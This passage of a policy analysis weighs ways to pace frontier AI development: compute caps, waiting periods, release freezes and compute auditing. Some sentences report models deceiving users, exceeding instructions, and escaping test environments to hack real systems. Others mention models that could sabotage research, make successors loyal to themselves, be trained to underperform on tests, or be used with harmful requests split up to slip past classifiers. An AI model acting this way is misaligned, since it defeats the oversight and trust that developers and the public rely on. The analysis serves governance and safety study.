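Setting the limit by capability would avoid the question of dates, but auditors would have to measure capability, which is harder than checking a date. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but admits that a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model on AI research tasks to see what it can do.

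### What counts as helping with research?

Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, which is hard to check. Using a new model to find security flaws is clearly allowed, and using it to design a better training method is clearly forbidden. Other uses are harder to classify, such as writing a tool that monitors AI agents and also makes them more productive, checking an older model's code, or suggesting an experiment to a safety researcher that turns out to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean, who face the same problem in classifying compute, acknowledge that capabilities work has no crisp definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as no permitted work can do much to advance capabilities.

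Annawang's rule is simpler to enforce than Anthropic's because, except in emergencies, it permits only safety testing during the wait. If a harmful model were already causing damage, an auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early to respond. But safety researchers would have to use older models for their own work during the wait, including any work on controlling the new one.

The AI Futures Project would have auditors review what models are doing inside the company and decide whether it counts as AI research. Ideally the rule would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but the project would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around. Another of its options is to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety research that companies must publish, and ban the newest models from all other AI research, including unpublished safety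 work.

Any of these rules needs a record of which model did what. Larsen and Dean want companies to log each internal use of a model, recording the model, the user and any AI research jobs it started. An auditor could then search the log for uses of models that were still in their waiting period. The search works only if the log is complete. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns that a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors, so auditors must account for the company's compute even when the rule doesn't mention it.

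Cheating on a waiting period might also take fewer hidden chips than cheating on a cap. A company needs a lot of hidden chips to gain much from breaching a cap. During a waiting period, a few researchers could gain something by using a small number of hidden chips to ask the newest model which experiments to run, then running those experiments on permitted chips. How much they would gain depends on how much better the new model's judgement is.

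Patel's amendment would tie the wait to release, making breaches easier for outsiders to spot. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, proposes a similar rule without the 90 days, but acknowledges that it would not be enough to pace development by itself. Both rules would currently constrain Anthropic tightly because it has paused general releases of new frontier models. Under Patel's rule, it could not use a withheld model to build the next one until 90 days after releasing it to the public.

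## What freezing releases does while research continues

Anthropic has done the reverse of what Patel proposes. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, which its own staff were already using "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was a smaller improvement than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, but the people building its successors had a model that customers didn't. A release freeze of this kind can affect the speed of AI development only indirectly, through money, chips and what rivals can copy.

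### Models held back in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI thought its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to publish in full. It released increasingly large versions from May and the whole model in November, probably in part because alternatives had become available by then, according to The Decoder. After that, companies mostly preferred to release their models with guardrails.

Anthropic withheld a model again in April 2026. It considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at getting past cyber defences for a public release, so it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The freeze lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone in June. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company had become "more confident" in its guardrails.

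Three days after the launch, the US government banned all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports the company's explanation that the government apparently believed it knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. It adopted new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and launched the model in September. On 28 September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves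 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

Customers lost little. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two sister models, Sol and Luna, that same month. The company worked on making later models safer, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, perhaps a month after the cancelled model would have.

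Anthropic's November pause covers the general public release of every new frontier model. Its misuse classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and block harmful ones, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", Amodei wrote. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this passage but applies the six weeks to the release pause instead of the postponed training run. The release pause has no end date and will last until the classifiers improve. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay doesn't affect models already on sale, while the release pause covers only new ones.

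How these freezes end depends on the reason for them. A company that withheld a model because its classifier was inadequate can improve the classifier without changing the model, then release it. Deception comes from the model's own training, so OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 and moved on to a successor. Neither reason required anyone to stop research.

### What a freeze protects against

A release freeze mainly protects against misuse by customers. In September Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. It warned that even lone individuals can now create threats that were impossible a year earlier, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

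Hacking is the clearest example of how a delay can help. When someone discloses a flaw in a widely used program, the maker usually offers a fix, but the fix protects only the people who have installed it. Attackers used to need weeks to turn a disclosed flaw into a working attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that its Mythos-class model could sometimes do it in hours or even minutes. If defenders get such a model first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help, and most of those repairs will still hold when the model goes on sale. April's restricted release gave defenders this early access. A freeze that also shuts out defenders loses much of the benefit.

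The classifiers are supposed to make a later general release safe. The hacking classifier blocks single harmful requests, such as for help with planning an attack, writing an exploit or evading defences. An attacker can split the work into many requests that each look harmless, which is probably harder to catch.

One company's freeze also protects people only until a rival's model is as good. The leading American companies are so close in capability that a freeze no other company joins protects people for a few months at most. OpenAI lifted its restrictions on GPT-2 after others had built comparable models.

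A freeze can also make change less abrupt by giving employers, schools and governments more time before a new ability arrives. But the ability keeps growing while they wait. If a company would have released an improvement every two months but holds them all back for six months, its customers get three improvements at once. Anyone worried about sudden change should therefore care as much about how a freeze ends as about how long it lasts, and prefer a release in stages.

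### What goes on inside the company

The incidents that started the 2026 debate happened before the models involved reached customers. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. A release freeze would not have prevented any of this, because it allows testing to continue.

In response, the companies went further than a release freeze. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after it disclosed three incidents in July, and briefly paused its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for several weeks. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by September.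 OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from customers dealt with only part of the problem. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is at least a nuisance to customers, but a company's own staff may give the same agent access to the code and chips they use to build the next model. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The company should then stop using the model in its own work until it has good safeguards, but a release freeze doesn't require that.

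Anthropic took a step in this direction when it limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Lifland agrees, and accepts that officials would have to make contested judgement calls, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

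A withheld model can also be stolen. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights (a trained model's parameters) as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep such attackers out. A freeze may lower the risk slightly, because the company doesn't have to copy the weights to every data centre that serves customers. But classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief could run the stolen weights without them. The thief would then have abilities that the defenders shut out by the freeze had been unable to study.

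### What outsiders can't see

Releases also let outsiders examine a model. Anthropic published a 319-page safety document with Fable 5, and within days AI researchers and other users objected to a guardrail described deep inside it. Fortune reported that the reaction prompted the company to be more open. By contrast, the public knows about Model 2 from a risk report that Anthropic chose to publish, and can't try the model to check whether the report is right.

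The delay between building a model and releasing it matters more as research speeds up, because unreleased models then get further ahead of public ones in the same number of months. Legislators, security teams and independent scientists would be preparing for the public models while labs already had more capable ones.

Embedded evaluators can fill some of the gap, and Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now do this at Anthropic. They know things the public doesn't, but a few organisations can't find everything that millions of users would. Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. This would help when a model is under a freeze, because the duty to report would no longer depend on a launch.

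### Letting the public go first

The AI Futures Project would rather customers got each new model before the company could use it to build the next one, and its nine-month rule for models used in AI research would probably have that effect. The project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond, since people would encounter each new ability before it had sped up further AI research. It would also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage AI research or train their successors to share their aims.

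| Danger | Company first, public later | Public first, company's research later |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Postponed | Arrives at once |
| Rivals train their own models on its answers | Postponed | Arrives at once |
| Someone steals the weights | Little changed | Little changed |
| The model speeds up AI research | Arrives at once | Postponed |
| The model sabotages research or its successor | Arrives at once | Postponed |
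| Outsiders are unprepared for what the company has | More likely | Less likely |

A company-first order suits a model whose main danger is misuse by strangers, such as one that gives expert help with biological weapons, while a public-first order suits a model that is harmless in most hands but very good at AI research. But hacking and AI research both depend heavily on software skill, so one model is likely to pose both dangers, and then neither order is safe.

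A company could give a new model to selected defenders, release it to the public once the safeguards work, and only then use it in its own capabilities research. Anthropic's current rules don't require this order. Its researchers may use a new frontier model to improve later ones after the 14-day wait, while customers don't get it until the release pause ends.

### Chips that no longer serve customers

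A freeze can even speed research up. The example company from the discussion of compute caps spends 64% of its compute on research and 19% on customers. If it stopped serving customers and moved all 19 points to research, its research compute would rise by about 30%. The slowdown formula, run in reverse with the same illustrative values, gives progress about 1.2 times as fast, so six months' progress would take about five.

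This is an upper-end figure because the companies that froze releases in 2026 kept selling their older models, which still need chips to run. A freeze would free only the chips set aside for the new model, and a company might use some of those to serve more customers with the old one. If 5 points moved instead of 19, progress would be about 6% faster.

An inference floor would prevent the shift, but it is awkward to combine with a freeze because a company would have to find enough demand for its older models to meet the floor.

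### When lost income slows research

A company with less revenue can afford fewer chips, so a freeze might slow research later on. The example company, with 83% of its compute in research instead of 64%, would do research no faster than before if lost income left it with about 23% fewer chips. This break-even point doesn't depend on the disputed parts of the slowdown formula, because the company's research compute is the same as it was. If only 5 percentage points of its compute moved to research, a loss of about 7% of its chips would be enough.

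Whether a freeze slows a company's research depends on how long it lasts and how the company pays for its chips. Suppose the company's stock of chips would have grown 2.2-fold over the next year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. In the extreme case, research would slow only if the freeze held that growth below 1.7-fold. A few weeks without a new product is unlikely to do that, especially as companies order data centres long before they use them.

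Anthropic is in a particularly good position to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. That is more than OpenAI's entire compute commitment for 2026. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and he counts the release delays among its costly choices.

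Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, after dipping below the $83 offering price the week before. This is weak evidence that freezes cost companies little, because the announcement covered much more than releases. According to Nolan, rumours that the company hadn't confirmed had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

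People have argued for years about whether withholding models slows AI by reducing funding. One reason to doubt it used to be that video games and general progress in the semiconductor industry made chips cheaper regardless of what AI companies sold. That argument is weaker now that AI companies buy so many of the chips. A second reason still applies, since a company such as Google can pay for AI research out of its other businesses. A long freeze would therefore hurt a company that depends on selling its models much more than one that doesn't, and the second might take the lead.

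### Slowing the companies behind

A release freeze slows frontier research directly only if it also restricts what the company's own researchers may use. Patel's rule would do this. The government order in June also did, perhaps by accident, because it applied to foreign nationals employed at Anthropic, so some of the company's staff lost access to its best models along with foreign customers. None of the companies' voluntary freezes was designed to work this way, although Anthropic's separate limit on internal use comes close.

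Without such a restriction, a freeze probably slows the leader's competitors more than the leader. Competitors can distill a released model, which means training their own models on its answers, but they can't distill one they have no access to. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely. A release freeze would add less to the lead, because it cuts off only distillation and companies would still be developing new algorithms that others could steal.

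A longer lead helps a company that plans to use it for safety work. It would delay the first dangerous model only if the company used the extra months to slow down development.

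## Whether cheaper limits are more credible than a stop

A promise to slow AI development changes little unless others believe it. Rivals who doubt it will keep racing, and a foreign government may take it for a trick. Both have to judge whether a company or government will adopt the limit, whether it will keep to the limit when doing so harms its interests, and whether outsiders can check that it has.

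Companies are more likely to adopt a limit that does little harm to their business, and less tempted to abandon it. Anthropic could introduce a 14-day waiting period without asking anyone and would gain little by dropping it. No frontier company has adopted a complete stop. Whether outsiders can check a limit depends more on what it forbids than on how much it harms the business.

One purpose of a voluntary limit is to show rivals that a company is willing to hold back. A limit that requires little sacrifice does this less well, because a company that intended to race could accept it too.

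### What rivals can learn from a limit

Economists call a costly act that reveals something about whoever performs it a signal. Suppose a company gains 10 units of value if others believe it is careful, because rivals then hold back too and regulators leave it alone. Some companies really are careful. Others plan to race, and any restriction on research costs them more because they value the research more. With invented costs, their choices might look like this:

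| Limit | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a racing company | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 1 | 3 | Both |
| Compute cap with audits | 6 | 15 | Only the careful company |
| Complete stop | 14 | 40 | Neither |

A limit is informative to rivals when it costs a racing company much more than a careful one. Only the compute cap lets rivals tell the two apart. Both companies adopt the waiting period because it is so cheap, and neither adopts the stop because it is so expensive. A release freeze is a poor signal because a racing company can move some of the chips it saves into research.

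The example assumes that the racing company has to obey the cap. If nobody checks, it can announce a cap, ignore it and still collect the 10 units. The cap's credibility as a signal therefore depends on how good the audit is. A thorough audit also makes signalling less important, since rivals can see what the company is doing instead of guessing its intentions.

### What a company gives up

Under a cap, a company can earn money from the chips it takes out of research. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could then handle about 2.7 times as much use of its models, though it would probably have to cut prices to sell that much.

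A company can't make up for the lack of a new model by selling more of its current ones. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, so a model that never improves soon earns much less, especially if a rival offers a better one. A cap delays new models, while a complete stop leaves the company with nothing new to sell until the stop ends. If every company stopped, none would lose customers to a newer model, but all would have spent heavily on chips for research they could no longer do.

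elifland and romeo think compute caps and waiting periods are close enough in merit that, if one turns out to be much more politically feasible, supporters should push for that one.

### What everyone else gives up

The public would lose some of the benefits of better AI, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate what they are worth. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, but gives no total. It warns that any decision to slow down should not be taken lightly. Amodei's remark about accepting 9% growth instead of 10% was an illustration, not an estimate.

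Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, had not seen a great analysis of how much benefit a pause would give up, and tried to set one up. In the scenario, everyone can download a model as good as the best of mid-2026, but nobody may train a better one. Developers can still adjust it using a small share of the original training compute, improve the software around it and run it more cheaply, and companies can reorganise their work to use it. The loss from the pause is the difference between growth in this scenario and growth with new models, over one year, five years or longer.

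Suppose, for illustration, that new frontier models would add two percentage points a year to economic growth, and better use of existing models would add one more. A one-year stop would give up the two points and keep the one, leaving the economy about 2% smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been, until the gains from AI run out. A cap that slows progress threefold for a year would give up two-thirds as much, about 1.3%. But it would also delay progress by only eight months instead of twelve, so the public's loss per month of delay would be the same.

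That result is rough, because the chips a company moves out of research make existing models cheaper for everyone, and a stop would move more chips than partial limits would. Still, it suggests that partial limits are cheaper mostly because they delay AI development less. Their special advantage is that companies avoid a period with no new product.

The Institute for Progress would make any slowdown conditional. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or similar work. Such a limit is easy to adopt because it costs nothing until somebody decides that AI has reached the threshold. Anthropic has already tried a much more expensive conditional promise.

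### The pause that Anthropic promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards and promised a pause if the company's models got ahead of those safeguards. The policy's text, as reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the pause only "implicitly". Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

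The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces it to a footnote in the original policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover any case in which a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) blamed the state of testing as well as the competition. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. In addition, no company could put the higher safeguards in place alone, and RAND, a research organisation,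 had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights from state attackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the policy was supposed to push companies to build safeguards, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The embarrassment of missing a public target could provide that push without an unbreakable promise. He also thinks the expensive requirements distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had reached a threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it and undermined the judgements on which the promise depended.

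Anthropic has kept the less burdensome part of its policy, the ASL-3 safeguards it switched on in May 2025, which include classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It withdrew its promise to pause before ever having to act on it, at a time when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years.

This record favours less demanding limits, but it covers only one company, which could not make its rivals keep a similar promise. A law that bound all of them would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for its retreat. Williams and Freund therefore think that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should have pushed harder for regulation.

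The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 makes narrower promises. If Anthropic builds a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay further development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race against rivals with weaker safeguards, which is the most likely situation in an industry whose leaders are a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in November it postponed a training run though neither condition had obviously been met.

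Vague thresholds are still a problem. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached the second threshold.

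Anthropic lost some trust through the retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many outsiders thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They came to prefer a policy in which the company is honest about what it will do. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt it could send the same signal by reporting that the risk was unacceptable and carrying on. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may treat the change as permission to weaken theirs.

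A compute cap that starts on a fixed date doesn't depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company has less reason to play down the danger, but it has a reason to mislabel its research.

### How auditors would check a cap

Chips are easier to inspect than most of what AI companies do. Scientific advisers to the United Nations point out in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work.

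Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on what kind of chip, with what code and data, and which other jobs or agents it started. The company would convert time on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capability work or something else. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish the share of computing that went to each category, along with its method and an estimated error rate. An outside auditor would verify the report, which would also list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

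Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability work, chosen at random with bigger projects more likely to be picked. This makes large-scale mislabelling hard to hide. If 5% of the compute in that category really went to capability work, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over two reports it rises to 95%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability work from the company's own description.

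Sampling also can't find a job that was never logged, so Lifland wants auditors to establish both that the logged jobs are what the company says they are and that no chips are missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers estimates of the total compute that five leading developers rent or use, each with a 90% uncertainty range. Such estimates might help outsiders spot a missing data centre, but they are too imprecise to reveal that a few per cent of a company's compute is missing.

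Larsen and Dean would make misreporting legally risky. Companies would first make the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later in financial reports or under a regulation with real penalties. Executives could still lie, and employees could deceive them, but a chief executive who might be liable for a false number has a reason to check it carefully.

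Auditing could be a heavy practical burden. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson 2026) describes how METR had to rely on AI to read them, spent about $400,000 on it, and repeatedly asked OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise the limit on how much text METR could process. Since that was a single incident, auditing all of a company's compute every two weeks would mean checking small samples. An auditor who needs the company's permission to work faster also isn't fully independent.

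### Making safety research public

Classifying research is the step most open to abuse. A company under a cap can relabel a capability experiment as safety work more easily than it can hide a building full of chips. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, so the company may not even have to lie. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even if it is wrong about some individual projects. If theirs proves too hard to apply, they would also count narrow safety research, narrow product development or both towards the cap, which would leave the company less room for safety work.

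The AI Futures Project's publication rule would mostly avoid the question, because an auditor would only have to confirm that the company had published its safety work. Competitors would also read that work, and their engineers are probably better than a regulator at spotting a disguised improvement.

Safety researchers often need to work with the code and methods behind companies' best models, which the companies won't want to publish. If everything had to be public, researchers might turn to simplified experiments that are less informative about the models people actually use. So the project would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see everything and make sure that any gain in capability was made public.

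Publishing such gains removes the cheating company's advantage but spreads the improvement to everyone, including companies outside the agreement. A second option avoids this by keeping safety research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research, estimate how much the company could gain by applying its results to its frontier models, and adjust the allowance. But they would then have to judge research, which publication was supposed to spare them.

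### Is a ban easier to check than a percentage?

An auditor can prove that a company broke a ban by finding one forbidden training run. To prove that it broke a 15% cap, the auditor has to count all of its compute, classify it and show that the capped share exceeds 15%, and the company can dispute every step. A violation of a ban is easier to prove, which is partly why the AI Futures Project would start with a temporary pause. It also thinks the US government could require some form of pacing today with almost no preparation.

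Nearly everyone who proposes a ban wants people to keep using existing models, so the chips would stay on. Because a data centre that serves customers can look much like one that does research, auditors would still have to confirm that the customers are real and aren't doing research for the company. A ban of this kind therefore needs the same accounting of compute as a cap.

Switching off the chips is easy to check but very expensive, because people also lose the existing models. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks the technical tools for checking a treaty aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could run again. The AI Futures Project likewise expects that unprepared countries might have to shut down most of their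 AI chips for a time.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who worked inside companies and data centres, questioned staff and examined the hardware could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. But training runs are large and take weeks. Small experiments are harder to spot, and most research compute goes to work other than final runs. The plan also requires governments to let inspectors in, and rival governments may refuse.

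Better auditing would help a cap and a ban alike. Larsen and Dean say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the company's compute, the slowdown formula gives these results, with the same illustrative values as before:

| Limit | Slowdown if the company obeys | Slowdown if it hides 6 points of research |
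|---|---|---|
| 15% cap | 3.1× | 2.4× |
| 5% cap | 7.3× | 3.9× |
| Complete stop | No progress | 6.3× |

A ban that leaves chips running would slow a determined cheater only about sixfold, though that is still far more than a 15% cap would achieve. Violations of a ban are easier to prove than violations of a cap, but a company can evade both by the same methods, and it gains more from evading a ban.

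### The charge of bad faith

Some people doubt the motives behind pacing more than the methods. Critics in the United States have called it a way for leading companies to protect their position. Collins (2026) reports in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that Beijing called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up quickly.

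Beijing's suspicion has some basis in what Amodei wrote. In the essay where he asked for a slowdown, he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wants the United States to stay ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a request for China to accept second place. But an American slowdown would be an odd way to beat China, since by itself it shortens the American lead, which is Trump's objection.

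The charge of commercial motive is harder to answer. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and withheld models, but its shares rose when it announced this, so the cost may have been small. Audits would help, because outsiders could see whether a company was holding back without having to trust its reasons. The AI Futures Project notes that compute limits would apply equally to all frontier companies, which makes them harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes than rules based on judgements of risk. But an equal percentage cap could still favour the leaders, because a company with twice as many chips would keep twice as much research compute, largely preserving the existing ranking.

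Leicht attributes part of the suspicion to the word "pacing" itself. As long as nobody has defined it, opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can claim benefits that no real policy would bring. A specific rule would at least let people argue about who gains from it.

Some people with no stake in the industry also want a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Many of josefely's friends want a slowdown for everyday reasons such as lost jobs, and the article tries to explain to them how hard it would be for one country to slow down alone.

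John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that he had been leaning towards seeing the calls for a slowdown as purely performative. He then decided that whether they were performative almost didn't matter, because the United States and China both have enormous incentives to keep going. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually became serious enough that the rivals had to talk about limits.

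### How long the United States could hold back alone

If China refused to join, any American limit would last only as long as the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, or about a year if American companies halted, because China would then have less to copy.

These two estimates also allow a rough comparison with milder limits. Suppose that the gap stays constant while the United States moves at full speed, and closes in 12 months if the United States stops. Suppose too that Chinese progress slows in proportion as American progress slows. If the United States moves at a fraction u of its full speed, the lead lasts:

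time until China catches up = 12 ÷ (1 − u) months

| American limit | Time until China catches up | Delay to American progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 12 months | 12 months |
| 7.3× slowdown, as under a 5% cap | 14 months | 12 months |
| 3.1× slowdown, as under a 15% cap | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2× slowdown | 24 months | 12 months |

On these assumptions, every limit gives the same year of delay, and a milder one spreads it over a longer period. This agrees with the project's view that domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so, but it rests on the project's numbers. If a halt gives the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, everything in the table halves. If China could copy almost as much from a slow American industry as from a fast one, the lead would run out sooner under the milder limits. A fixed percentage cap would also weaken as companies bought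 more chips, so the government would have to keep tightening it to maintain the same slowdown.

No American government is likely to use up its whole lead over China. The AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also thinks China might choose to slow down, and that the experience of slowing down would make it easier to set up an international agreement later. *America First* opens by claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model. The essay points out that the supposed need for global coordination depends on the assumption that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

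If American companies raced to build superhuman AI while their security was weak, China could steal it and have the same abilities almost at once. If the companies held back and spent the time on security, the project thinks they might have a larger lead when the most dangerous models arrive.

In negotiations with China, a stop would remove any doubt that the United States is holding back, but Chinese leaders would know that it had to end within about a year. A 15% cap could leave another six months for talks, but American companies would still be building better models during that time, and China would have to trust the audits.

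## What the extra time is worth and whether it lasts

If the AI Futures Project is right, the United States could delay its progress by only about a year before China caught up. With so little time, it matters when the delay comes and how people use it. A month with models that are almost dangerous may teach safety researchers more than several months with weaker ones. Developers may also make up some of the lost time once the limit ends.

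### When a month is worth most

According to felipecalerof, the critical window for alignment research opens when researchers can reproduce dangerous behaviour in experiments and AI is good enough to help them study it. Amodei already finds today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Other dangers have different windows. For unemployment, the best time to prepare may be when AI has just begun to replace workers, because voters can then see the problem and politicians have a reason to fund income support.

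A pause that ends before the window opens delays the window without lengthening it. Suppose the window would open a year from now and companies would normally take six months to pass through it. After a six-month pause today, it opens in 18 months and still lasts six months. If companies instead carry on as usual for a year and then work at half speed, it lasts a year. The window closes 24 months from now in both cases, but the second gives researchers six more months with the models they most need to study.

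Nobody knows when the window starts, and people may not recognise it when they are in it. A slowdown that lasts until superintelligence doesn't need to be timed, but many of its months may fall outside the window. felipecalerof prefers a limit that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Researchers may also run out of things to learn from models at one level of capability, and then it makes sense to let capabilities rise a little before slowing again.

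A company that spends a year with an almost dangerous model also gives thieves a year to steal it and competitors a year to build their own. If nobody uses the time well, the delay could leave everyone worse off.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should start roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. In August, some of its members thought starting sooner was clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good, because an early start mostly lengthens the time before the milestone and does less for the more dangerous period after it. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may not agree that companies have reached the milestone until they have passed more dangerous ones.

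### Why a fixed cap gains most of its time early

A cap on research's share of compute makes each stage of progress take a few times longer, so it adds the most months to the stages that were slowest to begin with. When AI is speeding up research, those are the early stages. Suppose there are four stages, each half as long as the one before, and a 15% cap makes each take 3.1 times as long:

| Stage | Months without a cap | Months with a cap | Months gained |
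|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

More than half of the gain comes in the first stage, and only about a month in the last. If a month at each stage is worth twice as much as a month at the stage before, the month gained in the last stage is worth as much as the 8.4 months gained in the first. A limit that added 4.2 months, all in the last stage, would be worth as much as the whole cap. A real cap would do worse than in the table, because the company keeps buying chips and the slowdown is weaker by the last stage.

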